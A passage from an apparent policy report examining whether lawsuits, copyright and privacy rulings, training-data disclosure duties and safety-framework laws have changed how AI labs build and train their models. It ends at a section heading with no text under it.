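The ban is more likely to affect training at companies that publish their weights. If removing the filter from a downloaded model doesn't count as a "significant technical modification," these companies would need to clean the training data or train the model to refuse before release.

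According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

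Early enforcement has focused on distribution. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day later, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is "possible" that the ban changed how at least one lab trains its image models. A researcher checking this should start with models trained after July 2026, when the EU published the final text, or earlier if their developers were following the drafts.

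### Do lawsuits encourage care or silence?

Supporters of liability argue that a company takes more care when it has to pay for the harm it causes. The company usually knows its product better than any regulator does, and liability lets it find the cheapest way to make the product safer. Liability also covers dangers that no legislator thought of, such as the chatbot flattery in OpenAI's April update, which no rule prohibited at the time.

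Critics reply that liability can punish a company for testing its models. If a lab tests its model and finds that it gives dangerous advice to one distressed user in 50, the result makes later harm foreseeable, and a plaintiff's lawyer can show it to a jury. A lab that never ran the test has no such record. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise researchers to run fewer tests, or to discuss the results by phone rather than in writing.

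Court filings show why a lab might worry that its own records and statements could be used against it. The Raines' complaint relies on OpenAI's monitoring, which they say flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. They would not have had that count without the monitor. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the security incident involving Hugging Face. Casual remarks can also be used this way. In her testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) cited podcast interviews with Character.AI's co-founder, Noam Shazeer.

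Improving a model can also create evidence against its developer. Under a 1974 California Supreme Court ruling, a plaintiff in a strict liability case can use a later safety improvement to argue that the earlier design was defective. Lawyers for anyone harmed before October 2025 would want to show a jury that the old model passed only 27% of the psychosis tests.

OpenAI published those scores anyway, two months after the Raines sued. This suggests that lawsuits don't completely stop labs from publishing such results, though the company chose a time when it had good news to report. Outsiders can't know which tests it decided not to run.

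The clearest court finding of suppressed research involves a social media company. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. Meta called the advice routine. No comparable finding about a frontier AI lab has become public, but the advice at Meta became public only because a court examined communications that are normally confidential.

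Ignorance is also a weaker defence than the critics imply. Courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known, so a lab can be negligent for skipping an obvious test. The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for unusual dangers that other labs don't look for, which are also the ones the public most needs the lab to research.

A developer also risks committing a crime by testing whether its model will produce child sexual abuse material. The preamble to the EU's nudification ban recognises red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as a legitimate reason to generate such material, but only where national law provides a defence.

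### New liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly solves the problem of missing records. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company that destroys a test result could therefore lose the case.

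A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter, so choosing not to look for defects doesn't help it establish this defense. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove.

American law is developing state by state. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. An operator can probably comply with this second law with a filter and a referral to a crisis line. The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced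 in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide, including claims for defective design. It has not become law, so for now each state's courts decide whether a chatbot is a product and whether the way a lab trained it is part of the design.

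## Copyright and privacy claims over training data

An author whose book a lab copied into a training set can challenge the copying itself, while a user harmed by a chatbot's advice has to connect the answer to the training behind it. If the publisher of a drug reference sued over its dosage tables, filtering doses out of the model's answers would not undo the copying. The lab would have to pay for the tables, find a lawful copy or leave them out of future training. European privacy law can also apply directly to training, because it governs the use of personal data whether or not a model repeats it.

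These claims also tend to produce better evidence, because somebody at the lab had to obtain the files and court discovery may turn up messages about how they did it.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company had acquired its books.

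In early 2021, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. Mann downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis that June, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but Dario Amodei wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get "all the books in the world". Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and approached distributors instead. Anthropic bought millions of print books, many of them used. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

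American copyright law allows some copying as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Judge Alsup applied this test separately to the training, the scanning and the pirated library.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" because the models learned statistical patterns from the books to produce new text. The authors who sued objected that the models had absorbed their creative expression. Alsup answered that people also memorise good books and borrow from their style, and that charging them each time they did so would be unthinkable.

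The judge assumed that the models had memorised books almost word for word. This did not defeat fair use, because software around Claude kept copied text from reaching users, and the authors did not allege that any had got through. They could bring a different case if any ever did. The ruling therefore gives labs a strong reason to filter outputs but much less reason to change what they train on.

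Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had paid for. But Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that the downloads were a step towards training, but it had kept files it had decided never to train on. Alsup treated the library as a separate use that could not be justified by training, and held that buying the same books later did not cancel the infringement. He doubted that a lab could justify piracy even if it deleted the files straight after training, but did not have to decide that point.

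### What the settlement cost and what it required

A trial over the pirated copies could have ruined the company. American courts can award from $750 to $150,000 for each registered work that a defendant wilfully infringes, or between $362 million and $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 books eventually covered.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, plus $3,000 for each work above 500,000, under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). By then, authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books.

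The total comes to about $3,110 per covered book before lawyers' fees, or about $214 for each of the seven million files. Publishers Weekly explained that the total covers far fewer books than files because many files were duplicates or not books, and many titles had never been registered with the Copyright Office.

Alsup said Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books, but he didn't give a price per book. If it cost $20 to buy, ship and scan a used book, one copy of each book in the settlement would have cost $9.6 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Replacing all seven million files would have cost $140 million, or about 9% of the settlement. Buying all seven million books would have cost less than the settlement at any price below $214 a book.

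The settlement gives Anthropic 30 days from final judgment to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with every copy made from them. Anthropic must certify the destruction to the authors' lawyers, but it must keep any files it has another legal duty to preserve. It may keep its scanned books. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by the authors' lawyers, notes that the settlement covers only past conduct and gives no permission for future training.

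The settlement terms do not require Anthropic to change, retrain or withdraw any model. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of both collections and of Books3. Those may have been research models that were never released commercially, though Anthropic did not mention Books3 in its statement.

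### Did copyright law change how Anthropic trains?

Anthropic hired Turvey to acquire books six months before the authors sued, so their lawsuit did not lead the company to start buying books. This report therefore labels that supposed link "no path". It gives the same label to the claim that the settlement made Anthropic retrain a released model.

Copyright law is a much better explanation for the purchases. The phrase "for legal reasons" comes from Anthropic's internal records, which became public only because the authors sued. It is close to the conclusive evidence that researchers hope for. Alsup also found that engineers had put scanned books into the data for two models, which connects the purchases to training.

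Anthropic also wanted books as examples of good writing, but that motive does not explain why it paid for titles it already had. Six of the nine books at issue were in the pirated collections, and Anthropic then bought and scanned all nine. The claim that copyright law led Anthropic to buy books for training is "shown". The claim that copyright law also kept pirated books out of its commercial models is only "supported", because it depends on the company's own account.

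### Rulings since June 2025

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the 13 authors suing had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. But Chhabria thought authors would often win if they could show that machine-written books were crowding out their own, an argument known as market dilution.

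On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, drawing on thousands of headnotes, in which editors at the legal database Westlaw summarize the legal points in court decisions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in *Opinion of the Court* that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use, because its purpose was very similar to Westlaw's and ROSS meant to compete with Westlaw directly. ROSS's system returned passages from existing decisions and generated no text, so a frontier lab could argue that its own training is different. A lab that trained on a rival's product to replace it would face more legal risk.

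The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and as of November 2026 they were still waiting for a ruling on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Justice Department has supported the companies, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

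Two outside briefs in that case disagree about piracy, the point on which Anthropic lost. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that acquiring training material from "unsavory sources" is not a separate use and matters only for its effect on the market. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. If courts adopt Sag's view, labs will have less reason to buy books instead of downloading pirated copies.

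An EU copyright exception for text and data mining lets companies copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions, in the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the court on 3 November not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles.

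Szpunar discussed training anyway, arguing that it involves copying but does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm their owners. That reasoning favours labs that rely on the exception, although the opinion does not bind the court. He saw a possible infringement where a chatbot retrieves news articles in real time and reuses them in its answers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* took this as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. A lab could do that by changing how its chatbot retrieves pages, without any new training.

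National courts have disagreed about whether a trained model is a copy of its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights do not store them. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. If other courts follow Munich, filtering a model's outputs may not be enough, because the infringing copy would still be in the weights. Retraining could then become the cheapest sufficient response, at least for works that a model has memorised.

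Labs might also train their models in another country. Getty dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion because it could not show that any of the training took place in Britain.

### Licences and crawler rules

Under Alsup's ruling, a lab can buy a cheap used copy of a book and scan it, and the author earns nothing from the sale. A news archive behind a paywall is harder to get this way, so labs have more reason to license it. OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press archive in July 2023 and made a deal with the German publisher Axel Springer that December, two weeks before the *New York Times* sued the company.

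Fear of lawsuits may explain such deals, but labs also want current news for their chatbots' answers, and some licences cover both training and chatbot answers. Sag argues that licences bought for access or to avoid litigation do not prove that a broader market exists, and that licensing at internet scale is impossible. The Copyright Alliance argues that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. The claim that copyright law led labs to train on licensed text they would not otherwise have used is rated "possible".

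Website owners can refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated programs should not visit. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains. Within about a year, owners had fully restricted more than 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and more than 28% of its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4.

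Those figures measure what owners asked for, but a lab may ignore a request or already hold an older copy of the page. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. Many of these bots fetch pages for live answers, so the figure is weak evidence about training. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to obey robots.txt when they crawl. This makes opt-outs more likely to affect future training data, but any effect on a particular frontier model is still only "possible".

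### European users' posts at Meta and X

Meta planned to begin training on European users' public posts on 26 June 2024, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis, as OpenAI had in Italy. The campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. On 14 June, Meta announced a pause at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board advised that legitimate interest could, under certain conditions, justify training AI models on personal data. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on European users' public posts, and Meta went ahead with clearer notices and a simpler objection form.

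In May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, but it gave users no way to opt out until July. In August, the Irish regulator took X to the High Court in Dublin. X promised the court that it would stop using the disputed posts, and it made the promise permanent in September.

| | Meta | X |
|---|---|---|
| Data left out | Public posts and comments by adults in the EU | Europeans' public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 |
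| For how long | About 11 months, until 27 May 2025 | Permanently |
| What stayed out afterwards | Data from people who objected | The posts covered by the promise |
| Effect on models | Models trained during the pause presumably lacked the posts | No announced duty to retrain Grok |

Llama 4 is the model most likely to have been affected by Meta's pause in training on European users' posts. Meta released it in April 2025, and its model card lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data. The pause still excluded European posts, so the posts used to train Llama 4 presumably came from users elsewhere. The claim that the Irish regulator caused this gap is "supported" because Meta gave the regulator's request as its reason for the pause, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

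Once Meta resumed, it could train its next models on most of the same posts, as well as newer ones people had written during the pause. For users who did not object, the regulator only delayed training on their posts. People who did object kept their data out of later models, a lasting change but probably a small one in a dataset of this size.

X permanently gave up fewer than three months of data, but its promise did not cover posts from other periods, and in April 2025 the Irish regulator opened a new inquiry into Grok's training. The claim that the court case kept the disputed posts out of later training is "supported", since breaking a promise to a court would be risky. There is less reason to think the case changed any model X had already trained. Grok-2 came out on 13 August 2024, five days after X first made its promise, which left little time to retrain a large model. If X had already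 trained Grok on those posts, their influence probably remained in the model.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can go further than Ireland's did and require companies to delete trained models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022, the FTC required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to delete any algorithms derived from data it had collected unlawfully from children.

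These orders affect the model itself, so a company cannot comply just by publishing a new policy. But neither company was a frontier lab, and their models were far cheaper to replace than a large language model. Ordering a lab to delete its main model would take a product away from millions of users and might destroy a pre-training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a regulator would probably look for a milder remedy first.

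European authorities have a similar power. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion that listed erasing a dataset, or the model itself, among the measures they could impose for unlawful training. In the New York case, the *Times* asked in its original complaint for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. If a court granted that request, OpenAI would have to replace models it had already trained. Anthropic's settlement did not require Anthropic to do this.

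### Did the models learn anything different?

The evidence that law changed training is better for copyright and privacy claims than for purchasing terms or injury lawsuits. Anthropic cited legal reasons in its internal records, Meta publicly named the regulator that asked it to stop, and X made its promise in court. The specific data involved is also known in each case, such as a collection of books or three months of posts, whereas most claims about safer models leave out what a lab changed.

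Critics can reply that labs changed the source of their data but not what their models learned. The Anthropic case mostly supports this. After the company switched to lawful copies, its library held more of the plaintiffs' books than before. A model learns much the same from a scanned novel as from a pirated one, apart from any scanning errors.

Leaving data out of training can lower a model's performance, but perhaps only in some subjects. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web data with and without the sites that had opted out of crawling. Respecting the opt-outs barely reduced the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The models were much smaller than frontier models, so the size of the effect could differ in a commercial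 system.

The critics' point is less damaging to copyright law than to privacy law. Copyright is meant to give owners control over copying and a chance to be paid, not to keep a model from learning what a book says. But people who did not want Meta to train on their posts got only an 11-month delay unless they filled in a form.

Copyright claims are therefore unlikely to be much help to a government that wants to change what information models can provide. The publisher of the dosage tables would probably accept a licence fee, and the next model would provide the doses just as accurately.

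## Duties to publish a summary of training data

Article 53 of the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not anyone sues. Rights holders need to know what a lab used before they can act. The publisher of a drug reference, for example, can sue a lab or sell it a licence only if it learns that the lab used its dosage tables. Authors learned the details of Anthropic's pirated library by suing.

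### What developers must publish

The EU duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data by the day of release, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers of open models must publish one too. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027.

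California gave developers until 1 January 2026 to publish a summary of their training data, and its law covers systems released since January 2022, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The "high-level summary" must address twelve topics, and developers must post one before they release a substantial update, including one made by retraining or fine-tuning. The law sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

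| Subject | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three size bands each for text, images, audio and video | Number of data points, for which a range is enough |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest | Sources or owners |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type (text, images and so on) | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
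| Other private datasets | Names if already public; otherwise a general description | Sources or owners |
| Crawled websites | Names of crawlers, period of collection, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Sources or owners, with no separate list of domains |
| User data | Whether chats or other products supplied any, and which products | Whether the data includes personal information |
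| Synthetic data | Which models generated it | Whether the developer used any |
| Dates | Latest date of collection | When collection took place, whether it continues, and when the developer first used the data |

The EU summary covers every stage from pre-training to post-training, but not how much of the data came from each source. It gives very little detail about licences. A lab that had licensed a drug reference, for example, would tick "yes" for licensed data and "text" for its type, without naming the publisher. The Commission reasons that the publisher already knows about the licence because it signed the contract.

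### How a summary could change the data

A disclosure duty could lead a lab to change its training data. A lab that has to name a source may expect a rights holder, regulator or journalist to use that information, decide that the source is not worth the trouble, and have its data team leave it out. The EU's fines give a lab little reason to do this, because it can avoid them by describing its data accurately, so the pressure has to come from the people who read the summary.

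Suppose a lab thinks that naming a certain dataset would add two percentage points to its chance of facing a claim as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The expected cost of naming it would be $30 million, so the lab would have a reason to drop the dataset if it could replace it for less.

A lab may be able to keep a dataset without naming it on the EU form. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the lab used. For a lab with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. Books3, one of the pirated collections that Anthropic downloaded, would come to about 20 billion tokens if its nearly 200,000 books averaged 100,000 tokens each. The lab could cover a collection of that size with a general description.

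A lab could also buy a dataset from a broker instead of crawling the same websites itself. It would then have to publish only a general description of the data, without a list of domains. The European Commission foresaw some of these moves. It told developers not to split a dataset to stay below the 3% threshold, and it asks for information about unreleased models that generate synthetic data, so that a lab can't use such a model to hide the original source.

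Knowing a dataset's name may not be enough to find out where its data came from. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study of 11,682 popular dataset pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 3.47% described their source data.

The list of domains is probably the field most likely to change what a lab collects. A large newspaper's website would presumably be on it, and the newspaper could take the list to a lawyer, but an illustrator's portfolio would almost certainly fall outside the top 10% of domains that the list covers. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped an unlisted site, but this is voluntary.

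### Who published, and what they revealed

The largest developers were late in publishing their summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five EU summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect, so its summary was apparently five months overdue by then. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November and did publish a summary for it, but at least seven weeks late unless the researchers missed it.

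By July 2026, several of the largest companies had filed training-data summaries. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares eleven entries from nine developers.

| Model | Text tokens | Sources reported, out of six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Muse Spark, OpenAI GPT-5.5, xAI Grok 4.5 | More than 10 trillion | All six: public, licensed, other private, crawled, user and synthetic data |
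| Google Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 trillion | Answered only three of the six questions |
| Hugging Face SmolLM3-3B | More than 10 trillion | Public and synthetic |
| Swiss AI Apertus-70B | More than 10 trillion | Public |
| SpeakLeash Bielik v3 11B | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Public, licensed, crawled and synthetic |
| Bria 3.2 | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Licensed |
| Microsoft Phi-4 family (three entries) | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Answered some yes-or-no questions in prose |

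The top band has no upper limit, so GPT-5.5 shares it with SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. A lab with 30 trillion tokens could discard 19 trillion of them and still report the same band. The middle band is hardly more informative, since its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one. Bria volunteered a figure, "up to 19.2 billion tokens", that readers could not have worked out from the band.

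The size field would therefore miss almost any change in data that a government might want. If the dosage tables came to a billion tokens, removing them from a corpus of 15 trillion would cut it by less than 0.01%.

The source categories are more useful because developers gave different answers. But "yes" to all six is the safest answer for a lab that uses some data from each category, and it gives a rights holder little to act on. All the answers are self-reported and unaudited.

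Maynard searched again and found six more summaries, including one from Adobe and further ones from Microsoft and Meta. Neither list includes Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral or DeepSeek. These companies may still have complied with the law, because Maynard may have missed a summary and older models have until August 2027. Maynard also found no summary for Kimi K2.5, but its developer, Moonshot AI, had to publish one only if it had put the model on the European market.

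The summaries California requires are even vaguer. Popular AI describes OpenAI's as a single account of all its systems that sorts the data into broad groups, such as public material, partner data and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. Outsiders can't use it to compare the data behind one model with the data behind the next.

### Openness before the duties applied

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The average fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. Some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

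Training data was among the subjects on which companies scored lowest. On average, they met 31% of the indicators on how they acquired data and 15% of those on the data's properties, such as size and languages.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

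IBM's score shows that a company can describe its data in detail and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want assurance about where a model's data came from, and it advertises its models as offering that assurance. A lab whose customers are mostly consumers gains less from openness. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright suits also discourage labs from being open about their data. If so, the fear of being sued, which is supposed to make a lab drop a source, may instead make it describe the source more vaguely.

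Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

Most of the scoring took place around the time the EU duty began, and Wan and colleagues judged that EU policy had affected transparency only minimally so far. The scores are therefore a useful baseline. xAI scored zero for data acquisition in 2025. A year later it filed a European form with brief answers to all six questions about sources, so the duty clearly changed what xAI publishes.

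### Has any lab dropped a source?

Maynard's comparison includes no lab that stopped using a source to avoid having to describe it. Bria trained only on licensed images, but it sells image models to businesses and so has commercial reasons to do that. Without a documented case, the claim that a disclosure duty changed a frontier lab's training data can't be graded above "possible".

Any change the duty made to labs' training data would be hard to spot, because there are no earlier summaries to compare the first ones with. The AI Act became law in 2024, and the AI Office began consulting on the summary template that July. A lab that didn't want to name a source could have dropped it then, a year before any summary was due, and its first summary would look the same as if it had never used the source.

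The summaries due by August 2027 for older models could supply the missing baseline. If a lab lists a website for a model from early 2025 but not for a later one, a researcher would know when the change happened, though not why. The site might have blocked the crawler, or the lab might have bought a licence, which would move the content to a section where the lab doesn't have to name it. Developers of older models can leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve.

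### xAI's suit and the trade-secret objection

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company makes three arguments: that the state is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation.

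On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

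xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the arguments on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws as well.

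The trade-secret objection is strongest where a summary would name particular sources. How a lab chooses and cleans its data accounts for much of the difference between its models and other labs', and xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account. The objection is much weaker for broad categories. California's lawyers say that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to publish, and xAI has since told the European public that Grok 4.5 used all six types of source, a disclosure from which a rival would learn almost nothing.

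### If the data stays the same

Supporters can defend these laws even if no lab changed its data. The Commission designed its form mainly to help people exercise existing rights, and a summary can do that after training is over. For example, an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings could get a dataset name and a collection period to check. Publishing a summary also commits the lab to a dated account of its data. If a lawsuit later reveals a major source that the lab should have listed, the omission could itself be a breach.

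Maynard notes that 38 organisations of creators and rights holders objected that the EU's package gives them too little information to act on. Lawsuits can get them more information, but not always easily. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a judge questioned Meta's claim that it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. If a company can give an answer like that under a court's supervision, a form that nobody checks work by work will probably miss a good deal.

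The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports California in the case, also makes a safety argument for disclosure. It argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a lab has done so unless it discloses its data. But a lab could complete both the EU and California summaries without revealing whether it removed such data. In the EU form, developers describe how they remove illegal content, but most papers on dangerous pathogens are legal. In California's summary, they state whether and why they cleaned their data, and a lab could answer that it did so to improve quality and safety.

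## Duties to publish a safety framework

In a safety framework, a lab commits to future tests. California and the EU now require the largest developers to write a framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. If a framework makes a release depend on a test result, these laws can make the lab's own condition legally binding.

### What the laws require

Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims, as Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. In the EU, the safety and security chapter of the code of practice sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's top tier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, but Meta has not and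 must show compliance in another way.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | The same, in more detail | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the AI Office and follow it; publish a summary where this helps to manage risk |
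| Report on each new model | Publish by release | Publish by release | Publish by release | Give it to the AI Office before release |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Disclose whether there were any | Disclose whether there were any | Annual audit of compliance | Independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer |
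| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Similar | Similar | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Does a bad test result bind the company? | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Partly |

The state laws cover catastrophes, such as a biological weapon or an AI cyberattack that kills or injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The EU Code also covers harmful manipulation. Every three months, large developers in California must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law applies to some models before release.

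None of these rules sets a minimum score that a model must reach. The state laws require a developer to describe its tests, report the results and keep the promises in its framework. A regulator can enforce a promise to block any model that fails more than 1% of its tests, but a lab that promises only to "carefully consider" the results can release almost any model. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

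The European rules come closer to binding a company to a test result. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risk, and those that sign the code of practice must justify to the AI Office their judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each company still proposes its own standard for acceptable risk, but the Office can ask for access to test the model, order safeguards or have the model withdrawn.

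### Which came first, the frameworks or the laws?

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, more than a year before a California senator introduced SB 53. The claim that the state laws led these two labs to start testing for dangerous capabilities is therefore rated "no path". The EU's influence is harder to rule out, because its legislators were already negotiating the AI Act in 2023.

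Companies also influenced governments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

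Governments may have had more influence on companies that wrote their frameworks later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers pledged to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. xAI's first draft is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. That timing suggests the pledge led xAI to write a framework, though it doesn't show that xAI changed how it trained or tested its models.

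### What labs changed in their frameworks

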